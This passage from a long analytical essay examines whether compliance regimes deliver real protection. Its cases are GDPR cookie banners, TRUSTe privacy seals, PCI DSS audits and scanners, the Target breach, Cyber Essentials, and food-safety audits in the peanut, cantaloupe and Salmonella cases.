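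Reject options tended to be more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) and, less strongly, in countries with more enforcement cases (0.42). These figures cover only 23 countries, and a country where people care about privacy may well have both an active regulator and careful publishers. One of the paper's authors works for the French regulator.

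The 2025 survey by Nouwens and colleagues looks much less encouraging. It covered 254,148 sites in 31 countries, and only 15 per cent of the banners met its minimum conditions. The choice of consent platform explained 17.8 per cent of the variation in compliance between sites, while guidance explained 0.8 per cent and past fines had no detectable effect.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If a French fine leads companies to change their banners in every country, a study that follows sites over time will show the improvement, but a comparison between countries with and without fines won't. Nouwens and colleagues warn against treating their result as proof that fines don't work. They also used a stricter standard. In their survey, 45 per cent of banners had a reject option on the first screen, but many of those failed because the option was harder to see or the visitor couldn't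 choose between purposes.

Direct complaints provide firmer evidence, because sites responded quickly. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb filed complaints about 500 sites that used the platform OneTrust, and by August 42 per cent had fixed the problems. So enforcement probably did change banners, though slowly and mainly in what a regulator can see on the screen.

The newest measurements of whether a refusal has any effect come from California, where the law gives people a right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. In late 2025, Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites and opted out in several ways, including through the industry's own standards. Of the advertisers they observed, 82.7 per cent never received a consent string in either of the industry's formats. Most sites had not adopted the standards, which probably explains part of this. But opting out by any method only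 slightly reduced the number of advertising resources that loaded. California's rules differ from the GDPR, so the study did not measure the TCF, although both systems depend on passing a string from one company to the next.

### Waldman's account and the software vendors

The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that much of privacy law has become symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt policies, impact assessments and consent records without providing the protection the law aims at. He builds on Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity but adds the vendors of privacy software, a group that matters less in her work on employment. When a vendor turns the GDPR into a dashboard, its engineers have to decide what counts as compliance, and its clients then adopt that interpretation, often without a lawyer reviewing it. Vendors also tend to present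 the law as a risk to the company, and complete paperwork reduces that risk whether or not it makes anyone's data safer.

Consent platforms fit this description well. According to Matte and colleagues, OneTrust advertised banners that would "maximize user opt-in". Dimova and colleagues report that some platforms let clients test which design produces the most consent, and suggest that a platform may keep more clients if its banners get more people to agree. In 2024, 55 per cent of sites using Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 13 per cent of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27 per cent of sites without a detected platform. So a vendor can make a site's banner better or worse than it would be otherwise. But the improvement over time was similar on sites with and without a platform, so the researchers credited website owners rather than vendors.

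Good evidence contradicts the stronger claim that the GDPR produced only paperwork. A study by Libert and colleagues, which Matte and colleagues cite, found 22 per cent fewer third-party cookies after the law took effect, although third-party content fell by only 2 per cent. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in advertising technology. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and other economists, dealt with that problem by using records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. It found that the European firms reduced both the data they stored and the processing they did.

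To store less data, a firm has to change more than its paperwork. The result doesn't show that firms deleted the most sensitive data, but data they no longer hold can't leak. The consent framework is unlikely to have caused this change, since it set out how to record permission and gave companies no reason to collect less. The legal duties and the threat of large fines are more likely causes. Waldman's account therefore explains the banners better than it explains companies' response to the law as a whole.

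### Why a privacy seal can attract the wrong sites

Long before the GDPR, American websites could buy a privacy seal. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, checked a site's privacy practices against its requirements and let the site display its logo. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's certifications with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. He found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it.

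His explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the other side least wants. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. If the check is easy to pass, dubious sites will apply in greater numbers and most will get a seal.

This can happen even when the check does some good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are untrustworthy. Half of those apply for a seal, but only a fifth of the 900 trustworthy sites do. The certifier approves every trustworthy applicant and rejects one in five untrustworthy ones.

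| | Honest | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 180 | 50 | 21.7% |
| Received the seal | 180 | 40 | 18.2% |
| No seal | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |

The check improved the pool of applicants, but a site with the seal is still more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The certifier would have to catch 30 of the 50 bad applicants just to bring the share of untrustworthy sites among those with the seal down to the 10 per cent average. Testing the check on known bad sites would show its weakness but not this effect, which depends on who applies.

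TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site can handle personal data as promised and still send too much email, but a shopper who saw the logo was unlikely to draw that distinction. Edelman also found that a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American business-standards organisation, did not have the same problem, so a certifier can avoid it.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. The company had promised to recheck certified sites every year but in many cases had not. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business. TRUSTe settled. The Commission's complaint was about broken promises, so a certifier that rechecked every site against equally weak requirements would not have faced the same charge.

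The GDPR's certification rules address part of this problem. Certifiers need accreditation, which they can lose, and a certificate expires after at most three years unless the certifier renews it. But applying is still voluntary, and the companies with the most to gain from a seal may again be those whose customers have reason to doubt them.

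## Cybersecurity: payment-card rules and basic controls

Shops that want to accept payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), whereas websites could choose whether to get a privacy seal. Because the requirement applies to careful and careless shops alike, the standard avoids the adverse selection that undermined TRUSTe's seal. It could still fail if companies that met every item were insecure, or if assessors passed companies that didn't meet them all, and researchers have tested both possibilities.

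### Who assesses whom

Visa led the work on the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. In 2006, Visa, American Express, Discover, JCB and MasterCard formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues counted 851 separate controls in the 2016 version (*Compliance Cautions*, 2020).

The card companies enforce the standard through contracts. Banks must show that they comply to remain members of a card network, and merchants must show their bank that they comply to keep their accounts. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describe three kinds of check on merchants:

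- Every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire.
- Every merchant has a security company scan its systems over the internet each quarter. The council keeps a list of approved scanning vendors.
- The largest merchants, those with more than 6 million transactions a year, also need an on-site audit by a qualified assessor. Those with 1 to 6 million may need one.

Most online shops are too small to need an audit, so their banks rely on the first two checks. The most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card company may fine the merchant if a breach later exposes the problem.

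An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that fines for non-compliance are common and run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the problem. If non-compliance leads to a breach, the company may also have to pay for services such as credit monitoring, or lose the right to process card payments. Few shops could survive without card payments, so shops have a strong reason to treat PCI DSS as the working definition of compliance, even though no US federal law requires it.

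### What perfect compliance leaves open

Six researchers on the Stevens team read three American security standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax agency's rules for protecting tax records, and one of the standards for the electricity grid. They assumed that an organisation followed every line exactly and did nothing more, and listed the security problems it would still have. They dropped any problem they could not all agree on.

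They then showed 49 of the 148 problems to four outside experts. In the table, "confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem or its effects in practice, and "plausible" means that it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Problems listed | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
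| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Three of the PCI DSS problems show how a company could meet every requirement and remain exposed. The malware section relied on antivirus software alone. Companies had to repair weaknesses that hired testers found, but the standard set no deadline and didn't say who should make the repairs. The assessor said companies often put repairs off, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The standard also protected only the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security on the systems next to it.

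One item in the tax rules did harm by making organisations force staff to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. An organisation with no such rule might have made a better choice. The tax agency had copied that part of its rules from an older NIST document, which NIST has since updated twice.

These results are good evidence that the problems exist, but they don't show how often attackers exploit them. The team chose the problems for the experts partly by how serious they seemed, so 36 out of 49 is not a fair estimate for all 148. Only one expert reviewed the PCI DSS problems. The grid expert, who had helped write many of the grid standards, said companion documents cover some of the gaps in the one the team read. Organisations also often do more than a standard requires. New York City's experts rejected two problems because the city already had extra safeguards.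 *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studies how providers of essential services add their own measures to fill such gaps.

The standards' owners responded differently. The PCI working group replied that its draft of version 4 already extended the rules to the whole network, and that it was considering the team's comments on ambiguous wording. The grid expert promised to raise the findings at future meetings, but the next revision was years away. The team tried to reach the tax agency nine times in three months and got only automated replies. MITRE, which helps run the public catalogue of software flaws, said that compliance documents were outside its scope. Someone who finds a flaw in a mandatory standard may therefore have no established place to report it, as there is for flaws in web browsers.

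### What the scanners let through

To test the assessors, Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop, planted 35 flaws in it and hired six scanning services, four of them approved by the council. Six of the flaws, such as storing customers' card security codes, can't be seen from outside. A remote scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those.

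The team first had each service scan the shop with every flaw in place. They then fixed only what that service told them to fix and asked for another scan, repeating this until the shop got its certificate. A merchant who cared only about passing might do the same.

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best found 21 of the 29 and made the team fix all of them, but it missed seven others that the rules also required merchants to fix. Two approved services that shared technology found 17 and required the team to fix only ten. The weakest, which was not on the approved list, found seven and required fixes for three. None of the six detected that the shop sent login details without encryption or that it contained planted database injection flaws, a type long included in OWASP's web list.

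Some of these failures were technical. The shop's records show that the scanners tried and failed to find injection flaws, which are hard to detect from outside. But all six found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, and four certified the shop anyway, although the council's guidelines call for automatic failure. Better detection would not fix this leniency, which may arise partly because the merchant chooses and pays the scanning service.

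The team then checked 1,203 real sites that took card payments, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. Of these sites, 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from compliant status. The most common flaw, found on 63 per cent of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking for tampering. Only one of the six scanning services had flagged it. Even if that item is left out as too strict, at least 43 per cent of the sites would still fail, because that many had two or more must-fix flaws.

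The live test is weaker evidence about scanners than the test with planted flaws, because the team assumed that the live sites had passed a scan but could not confirm it. Some sites may have sent their banks poor reports, or none. The study did not cover on-site audits.

The council passed the paper to the companies that run its tests of scanners. It said that it keeps changing those tests to prevent gaming, and that it warns or removes vendors after complaints from customers. But customers may struggle to know when to complain. Some vendors' terms forbid publishing test results, so Rahaman and colleagues left the services unnamed.

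### The Target breach

Large companies do get an on-site audit, and attackers have broken into several of them soon afterwards. Target's finance chief told a Senate committee in written answers that the security company Trustwave had certified the American retailer as compliant on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). Attackers entered Target's network less than eight weeks later, on 12 November. They took data from about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million people.

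The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers stole a login from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing and project management. From there they reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card details as customers paid. Security software raised several alarms, but Target's staff did not act on them. The company learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

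The contractor's login shows how a gap in a standard's scope can matter. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of one. Target reportedly seldom asked small contractors for a second proof. Days after the breach became known, Target hired the telecoms company Verizon to test its defences. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the testers found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store.

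By autumn 2014, Target (2014) had recorded $248 million in costs from the breach, or $158 million after insurance. A few months of the highest PCI fines would have been trivial by comparison, so a company that considered only the fines would have spent far too little on security.

*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) reports that Trustwave had given clean reviews to at least six other companies that later suffered breaches, including the payment processor Heartland. These breaches alone don't show that the audits were poor, because Trustwave had many clients and some would have suffered breaches even if its audits had been excellent. Judging the audits would require knowing how many companies Trustwave had passed and how often attackers broke into similar companies that had failed.

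### "No breached company was compliant"

The card industry's standard reply to such cases is that the breached company was not fully compliant at the time. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, told senators that Visa had yet to see a breach at a company that was "fully in compliance with PCI DSS at the time", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). Visa acted on the same view after the Heartland breach. According to SC Media's *Heartland again PCI compliant*, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers two months after the breach became public, and Heartland was later certified again.

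The reply may be true, but it would probably be true even if the standard did nothing to prevent breaches. Target said it had met about 300 requirements. If a company meets each of 300 requirements 99 per cent of the time, and lapses are independent, it meets all of them at once only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An investigator who examines such a company's systems after a breach will nearly always find a lapse, whether or not it let the attackers in.

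Three kinds of evidence could count against the reply:

- Investigators could inspect a random sample of certified companies that had not suffered a breach, as thoroughly as they inspect the victims. If 95 per cent of the sample also had lapses, finding one at a victim would mean very little. If only 20 per cent did, the standard would look protective.
- They could ask whether the lapse they found had made the attack possible. An out-of-date training record would not count.
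- They could look for an attack that went entirely through a gap in the text. The Stevens findings suggest that this can happen, because a company could have followed the 2016 text exactly and left the systems beside its card data unprotected.

Even if the reply is right, defending the standard this way casts doubt on the certificate. If Target was not compliant in November, either Trustwave missed the problem in September or the company lapsed within weeks. In both cases, a bank that relied on the certificate in November was relying on false information.

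Richey also said, fairly, that no standard could guarantee security and that PCI DSS was a minimum. She said fraud had fallen by more than two thirds over two decades, to 6 cents per $100 spent on Visa cards. The standard may have contributed, but Visa also improved its software for spotting suspicious payments over the same period, so the figure can't show how much of the drop was due to the standard.

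### Cyber Essentials and the 92 per cent figure

The best case for a security checklist is Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against the most common internet attacks. It has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. A company can get the basic certificate by answering a questionnaire that a certifier reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a hands-on technical test.

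According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The data came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. An insurance claim, unlike a completed checklist item, usually means that something went wrong, so this figure is closer to a measure of safety than anything in the PCI studies.

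The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, overstated the evidence when she said in a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary that the government could now "prove" that it works. Organisations choose whether to apply, and just over 31,000 held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Such a small group is probably unusual, and many may have had good security already. Some may also forget that they have a free insurance policy and never claim on it.

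A rough calculation shows how much this selection could matter. Certified organisations claim 8 per cent as often as the others.

| How often certified organisations would have claimed without the scheme, compared with others | Reduction due to the controls |
|---|---|
| Just as often | 92% |
| Half as often | 84% |
| A fifth as often | 60% |
| 8 per cent as often | None |

If the controls had no effect, certified organisations would have to have been less than one-twelfth as likely as others to claim even before adopting them. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the controls probably prevent a good share of claims. A trial could measure the effect by offering free certification to a random half of the companies that wanted it and comparing claims from both halves.

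The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* summary, the evaluation found that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that already use other standards. The minister added that organisations have fewer incidents involving their suppliers when they require certificates from them. This claim has the same weakness as the insurance figure, because a company that checks its suppliers' certificates probably checks them in other ways too.

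### Why one list may work better than the other

Cyber Essentials and the payment-card rules try to stop different kinds of attack. Cyber Essentials aims at common attacks that work on anyone with a basic weakness, such as an old program with a known flaw. Defenders know how these attacks proceed, and an attacker who meets an updated system will often move on. A large retailer's card data is worth weeks of effort, so its attackers look for weaknesses the payment-card rules don't cover, such as a refrigeration contractor's access to the retailer's network.

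Specific items help too. An assessor can check whether a company has installed its updates more easily than whether it has made every "significant change" to its systems subject to review, because the tax rules never defined "significant change". But specific items were not enough for PCI DSS. An unencrypted login page is a specific flaw, and six scanners missed it. Someone also has to test the assessors with flaws they don't know about, as Rahaman and colleagues did.

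It is too early to call Cyber Essentials the better scheme, because the evidence on the two schemes differs in kind. A fair comparison would require planting flaws at companies applying for Cyber Essentials and collecting insurance claims data from card merchants. Merchants that comply with PCI DSS might make relatively few claims, and some Cyber Essentials certifiers might miss planted flaws.

### Fixed lists and faster attacks

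AI has made this harder in 2026, because it helps attackers work faster and helps researchers find and record far more software flaws. Basic controls remain useful, and if most attacks still use known flaws, prompt updates matter more than before. The weak point is timing, because when a flaw becomes public on a random day, a merchant's next quarterly scan is about 45 days away on average. If the number of flaws doubles and merchants act only on scan results, about twice as many will be unpatched at any moment. A revised list could require continuous checks and shorter deadlines, but revision can take a long time, as the grid standard shows.

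The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a broader approach. The first standard to support it came out on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the standard sets out general cybersecurity principles for products such as routers, smart locks, browsers and password managers, including the cloud services they depend on. It covers how manufacturers manage security from design through production and maintenance to the end of support and decommissioning.

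General principles go out of date more slowly than a list of named flaws, but the first standard leaves the detailed requirements for each type of product to later ones. More than 30 standards are in preparation. Until the detailed ones are published, the maker of a smart lock has a common framework for managing security, but no detailed European standard under the Act for what the lock itself must withstand.

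## Food safety: hazard plans and private audits

American meat and poultry plants in the late 1990s had to meet detailed process and outcome requirements at the same time, unlike smart lock makers today. Each plant had to write and follow a plan for controlling hazards, and government laboratories tested its products for Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The two kinds of requirements can therefore be compared directly. Food safety also has two well-documented cases in which private auditors gave excellent scores to plants whose food then killed people.

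### How a hazard plan works

The planning method is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A company goes through production step by step, works out what could make the food dangerous, and finds the points where it can control each danger. For peanut butter, workers store raw peanuts, roast them, cool them, grind them and fill the jars. A plan for Salmonella would work like this:

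1. The company lists how the bacteria could get in. They may arrive on the raw peanuts, or reach the roasted ones through dirty equipment or a leaking roof.
2. It looks for the step that removes the danger. Roasting can kill Salmonella and no later step will, so the roaster is a critical control point.
3. It sets a minimum temperature and time for roasting.
4. Staff monitor every batch against those limits.
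5. If a batch falls short, they hold it back, roast it again or destroy it, and find out what went wrong.
6. Someone checks the thermometers, reviews the logs and tests some of the finished peanut butter.
7. The company keeps records of all this.

A temperature log is a process requirement, but a stronger one than a record that a meeting took place. Before relying on the temperature limit, the company is supposed to validate it by collecting scientific evidence that it will control the hazard. Nobody has similarly shown that reviewing the risks to disabled applicants makes a ranking tool treat them fairly.

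The method still depends on judgement, especially in the second step. The 2022 edition of Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene*, the international reference text, added tools to help companies decide which points are critical. A company that identifies no critical points will have no limits to monitor, and its records can still be in order.

### From space food to supermarket audits

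In the 1960s NASA asked the food company Pillsbury to help it make safe food for astronauts, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). Other food companies voluntarily took up the resulting method, HACCP. According to the Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2015), the industry was already using it when the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects American meat and poultry, adopted it.

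The push for hazard plans came from a 1993 outbreak in which undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children and made more than 700 people ill. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* describes how the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) proposed a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) rule in 1995 and completed it in 1996. Each plant wrote its own plan, which made the rule an early, large example of management-based regulation.

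Most other food comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had less power. In February 2009, one of its directors was still asking Congress for authority to require preventive controls for high-risk foods (Sundlof, 2009). Congress granted it in the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011.

Large retail chains had meanwhile begun requiring their suppliers to pass a yearly audit by an outside firm. In 2000 a group of these chains set up the Global Food Safety Initiative, which recognises private standards so that one audit can satisfy many customers. The supplier usually chose and paid the auditor.

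### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made peanut butter and peanut paste in Blakely, Georgia, for institutions and other food companies. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, originally the American Institute of Baking, gave the plant 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. In April another firm, NSF, gave it 91 out of 100. AIB's president reported both scores while defending his company in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009).

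Stupak (2009), the congressman who chaired the hearings, said in *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* that PCA had selected and paid AIB. In a press report quoted by Perishable Pundit, a spokeswoman for Kellogg, which bought PCA's paste for its crackers, said the auditors had to assess whether PCA followed federal manufacturing rules, including those on the plant's condition and cleanliness. She said they were also supposed to review PCA's laboratory results, but Kellogg did not yet know whether they had.

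Sundlof testified that PCA shipped products in 2007 and 2008 that had tested positive for Salmonella, and that government inspectors had not seen the records on their routine visits. According to AIB, seven tests came back positive in early 2008, and PCA shipped the product after negative retests. A negative retest is weak evidence that a product is safe, because contamination is patchy. If one portion in 20 contains Salmonella, a retest of one portion has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

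PCA's managers also fabricated certificates of analysis for some shipments, according to evidence the Department of Justice presented at their trial. An auditor with a checklist is unlikely to detect forged documents. But fraud does not fully explain the high scores, because Nestlé's own auditors had visited the Georgia plant in 2002 and found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for hazards such as Salmonella. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company.

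Some warning signs even appeared in the private audits. AIB and NSF both noted mould, weak leadership on quality and a risk of contamination spreading between products. An earlier audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no critical control points. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that Congressman Henry Waxman told the food executives this meant PCA "didn't have a plan to kill Salmonella". When a buyer looks only at a total score, many harmless items can outweigh a missing safeguard like this.

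Advance notice also made the visits less informative. A former manager told a newspaper that staff cleaned the plant thoroughly only before the yearly AIB inspection. Stupak quoted a December 2008 email in which the auditor began "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor", and told the hearing that the audit gave the plant a "superior" rating. AIB replied that this audit never took place, because PCA had gone out of business before the planned date in early 2009. AIB is probably right, since PCA filed for bankruptcy that February. The email shows that the plant got notice, but that notice can't have affected a rating the plant already had.

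The outbreak made 714 people in 46 states ill and may have contributed to nine deaths, according to the final count by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (*2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter*, 2009).

### Jensen Farms

On 25 July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours at the packing facility of Jensen Farms, a family cantaloupe farm in Colorado. He gave it 96 per cent, again a "superior" rating. Four days later the farm began shipping the melons involved in the outbreak, and the first patient fell ill on 31 July. The bacterium this time was Listeria, which is especially dangerous to older people. It infected 147 people in 28 states and killed 33 of them, according to CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012).

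The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how the farm got its score. A large retailer had supplied a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm hired one of them, Primus Labs. Primus subcontracted the work to a smaller firm, Bio Food Safety.

The auditor wrote on the front page of his report that the farm put no antimicrobial, such as chlorine, in its wash water. He took off no points for this, although the FDA later called the omission a probable cause of the contamination. He did take off points for wooden packing tables, hand-washing stations without hot water and pest-control stickers in the wrong place.

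Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, explained that under Primus policy auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had published guidance for cantaloupes but no specific regulations. "Guidelines are opinions", he told the committee's staff, while "regulations are law". The auditor in this case therefore recorded the hazard but deducted no points for it.

The audit may also have been poor by its own criteria. *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, by Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, reproduces a press comparison showing that the auditor gave the floors 10 out of 10 on criteria that included having no standing water. In September the FDA found that the building's design let water pool near the equipment. The floor may have been dry in July, but a good auditor might have noticed the poor drainage. FDA staff also found Listeria in 13 of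 their 39 samples.

One of the farm's attempts to improve probably made matters worse. Walzel had audited the farm in 2010 and given it 95 per cent. The owners said he then called their cooling equipment, which reused its chlorinated water, a potential "hotspot" and suggested they consider replacing it. They bought equipment that had previously processed potatoes and was hard to clean. The FDA named the replacement equipment as another probable cause. Walzel said he could not remember whether he had given any advice.

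Primus's president told the committee's staff that an auditor's job was to compare a client with current baseline standards, and that holding the industry to higher ones would make the firm "a rogue element". His position was reasonable, because growers can't prepare for an audit if each auditor adds personal rules. But it means somebody else has to act on the auditor's findings. The farm's distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

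Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and its clients passed 98.7 per cent of their audits in 2010. A pass rate that high would be reasonable only if dangerous facilities were very rare. If 5 per cent of the audited facilities were dangerous, the audits could have caught only about a quarter of them, even if every facility that failed was dangerous.

### What else affects an auditor's findings

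Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020) and found that inspectors recorded fewer violations as the working day went on and when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. Inspectors recorded more violations after visiting a place that had many. Some of the differences between scores therefore come from the schedule rather than from conditions in the kitchen. Managers could reduce this bias by limiting daily visits and sending inspectors to the riskiest sites first.

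Toffel and two other colleagues, Jodi Short and Andrea Hugill, studied audits of working conditions in factories and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. Their data can't fully separate the effect of payment from differences between suppliers, but an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, also suggests that payment affects what auditors report.

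The legal scholar Timothy Lytton has made the fullest case for and against private food audits. Governments have far too few inspectors to visit every farm and factory each year, but buyers can insist on a yearly visit anywhere in the world. Buyers can also set stricter requirements than the law's and revise them quickly. However, suppliers want an easy pass, and many buyers want a cheap certificate more than a thorough investigation, so audit firms compete partly on price and leniency.

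Lytton thinks private certification can work. His book *Kosher* (2013) describes how agencies that certify food under Jewish dietary law built a reliable system. Observant customers recognise the agencies' symbols and care about mistakes, and the agencies watch one another because each relies on ingredients that others have approved. Shoppers who bought Jensen Farms melons, by contrast, did not know that Primus existed.

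### Supreme Beef and the Salmonella standard

The 1996 meat rule combined hazard plans with performance standards, which limited the share of a plant's samples that could test positive for Salmonella. FSIS based each product's limit on the national average for that product, and set the limit for ground beef at 7.5 per cent. A plant that failed three series of tests in a row would lose its government inspectors, and without them it could not legally sell meat.

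Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas meat-grinding company, put its hazard plan into effect in June 1998. FSIS began testing in November and found Salmonella in 47 per cent of the samples, more than six times the limit. After the company made changes, a second series of tests found it in 20.8 per cent. Supreme Beef was heading for a third failure in autumn 1999, and it sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

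Supreme Beef provides about as clean a comparison of the two kinds of requirement as one company can. It had a hazard plan, but only a test of the product showed how bad the plan, the raw material or both were.

The company won in a federal appeals court, where Higginbotham (2001) wrote in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* that the standard went beyond the meat inspection law. That law covered meat prepared under insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it harmful, which the court read to mean that the harmful change had to happen in the plant. Supreme Beef argued that the Salmonella had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and the government did not dispute this. FSIS tested only the outgoing meat, so its results could not show whether the Salmonella came from the plant or the trimmings. The court also noted that Salmonella did not make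 raw beef legally unfit for sale, because normal cooking kills it.

The ruling took away the government's power to close a plant for exceeding the standard, as CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. Plants still had to have a hazard plan. FSIS could still test for Salmonella, and later began publishing how individual plants performed.

The court's reasoning makes sense if the aim is to judge a plant's hygiene, but bacteria in an undercooked burger can make people sick whichever company introduced them. The law already treated E. coli O157:H7, the strain in the Jack in the Box outbreak, differently by requiring meat companies to keep it out of the ground beef they sold. According to CFA, FSIS greatly increased its testing for that strain, and the industry invested heavily in reducing it over the next decade.

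### Whether fewer people fell ill

The most favourable study of the 1996 rule is by Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who worked for FSIS. They estimated that the rule prevented about 190,000 cases of Salmonella poisoning from chicken. Food Safety News presents this as the total for 1996 to 2000, while the chicken industry's NCC Washington Report (2012) presents it as the difference between 1995 and 2000. In their model, the share of contaminated chicken carcasses also fell by 56 per cent.

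The fall in contamination is better evidence than the estimate of illnesses, which depends on a model linking contamination to illness. Plants had to adopt hazard plans and meet the Salmonella standard over the same few years, so the study can't show which helped more.

In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) looked for an effect of hazard plans in 27,790 hospital cases of Salmonella among Americans aged 65 and over from 1991 to 2004. Nationally, the rate fell by roughly 5 per cent a year both before and after 1997. After 1997, the decline sped up in the Pacific states but stopped in a group of southern states.

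This doesn't refute the favourable estimate. The United States had about 1.4 million Salmonella infections a year, so the 190,000 cases would be about 14 per cent of a year's total even if they all occurred in one year. The hospital data put the yearly decline after 1997 anywhere from about 1 to 7.5 per cent, so a 14 per cent drop spread over several years could easily go undetected. The records also included infections from every source, such as eggs and vegetables. Chui and colleagues had no comparison group without the rule, and they acknowledge that hospitalisations might have been higher without it.

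In 2016, FSIS introduced performance standards that limited Salmonella contamination of chicken legs, breasts and wings. It expected contamination to fall by 30 per cent, according to *Assessing the effectiveness of performance standards for Salmonella contamination of chicken parts* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2021). Contamination fell by 75 per cent between 2012 and 2020, according to NACMCF (2023), a federal advisory committee on food microbiology. FSIS doubts that the standards alone caused the fall and suggests that pressure from retailers and better animal husbandry may have contributed, according to Food Safety Magazine. If retailers did contribute, private demands can work when they concern contamination and not just paperwork.

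Food Safety Magazine notes that the overall rate of Salmonella infection had not declined even though less poultry carried the bacteria, possibly because people also catch it from other foods. Americans also eat more chicken than they used to, which would offset some of the benefit of cleaner poultry. *Advancing Science-Based Approaches to Salmonella Control in Meat* (Calhoun, February 2026) still described Salmonella as the leading cause of bacterial food poisoning worldwide.

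### Recent failures and a withdrawn limit

Investigators traced a deadly 2024 Listeria outbreak to a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia. Government inspectors had repeatedly recorded mould, insects and dripping water there, but the plant kept operating. Replacing private auditors with public ones would not have solved that problem, because nobody acted on the findings in time.

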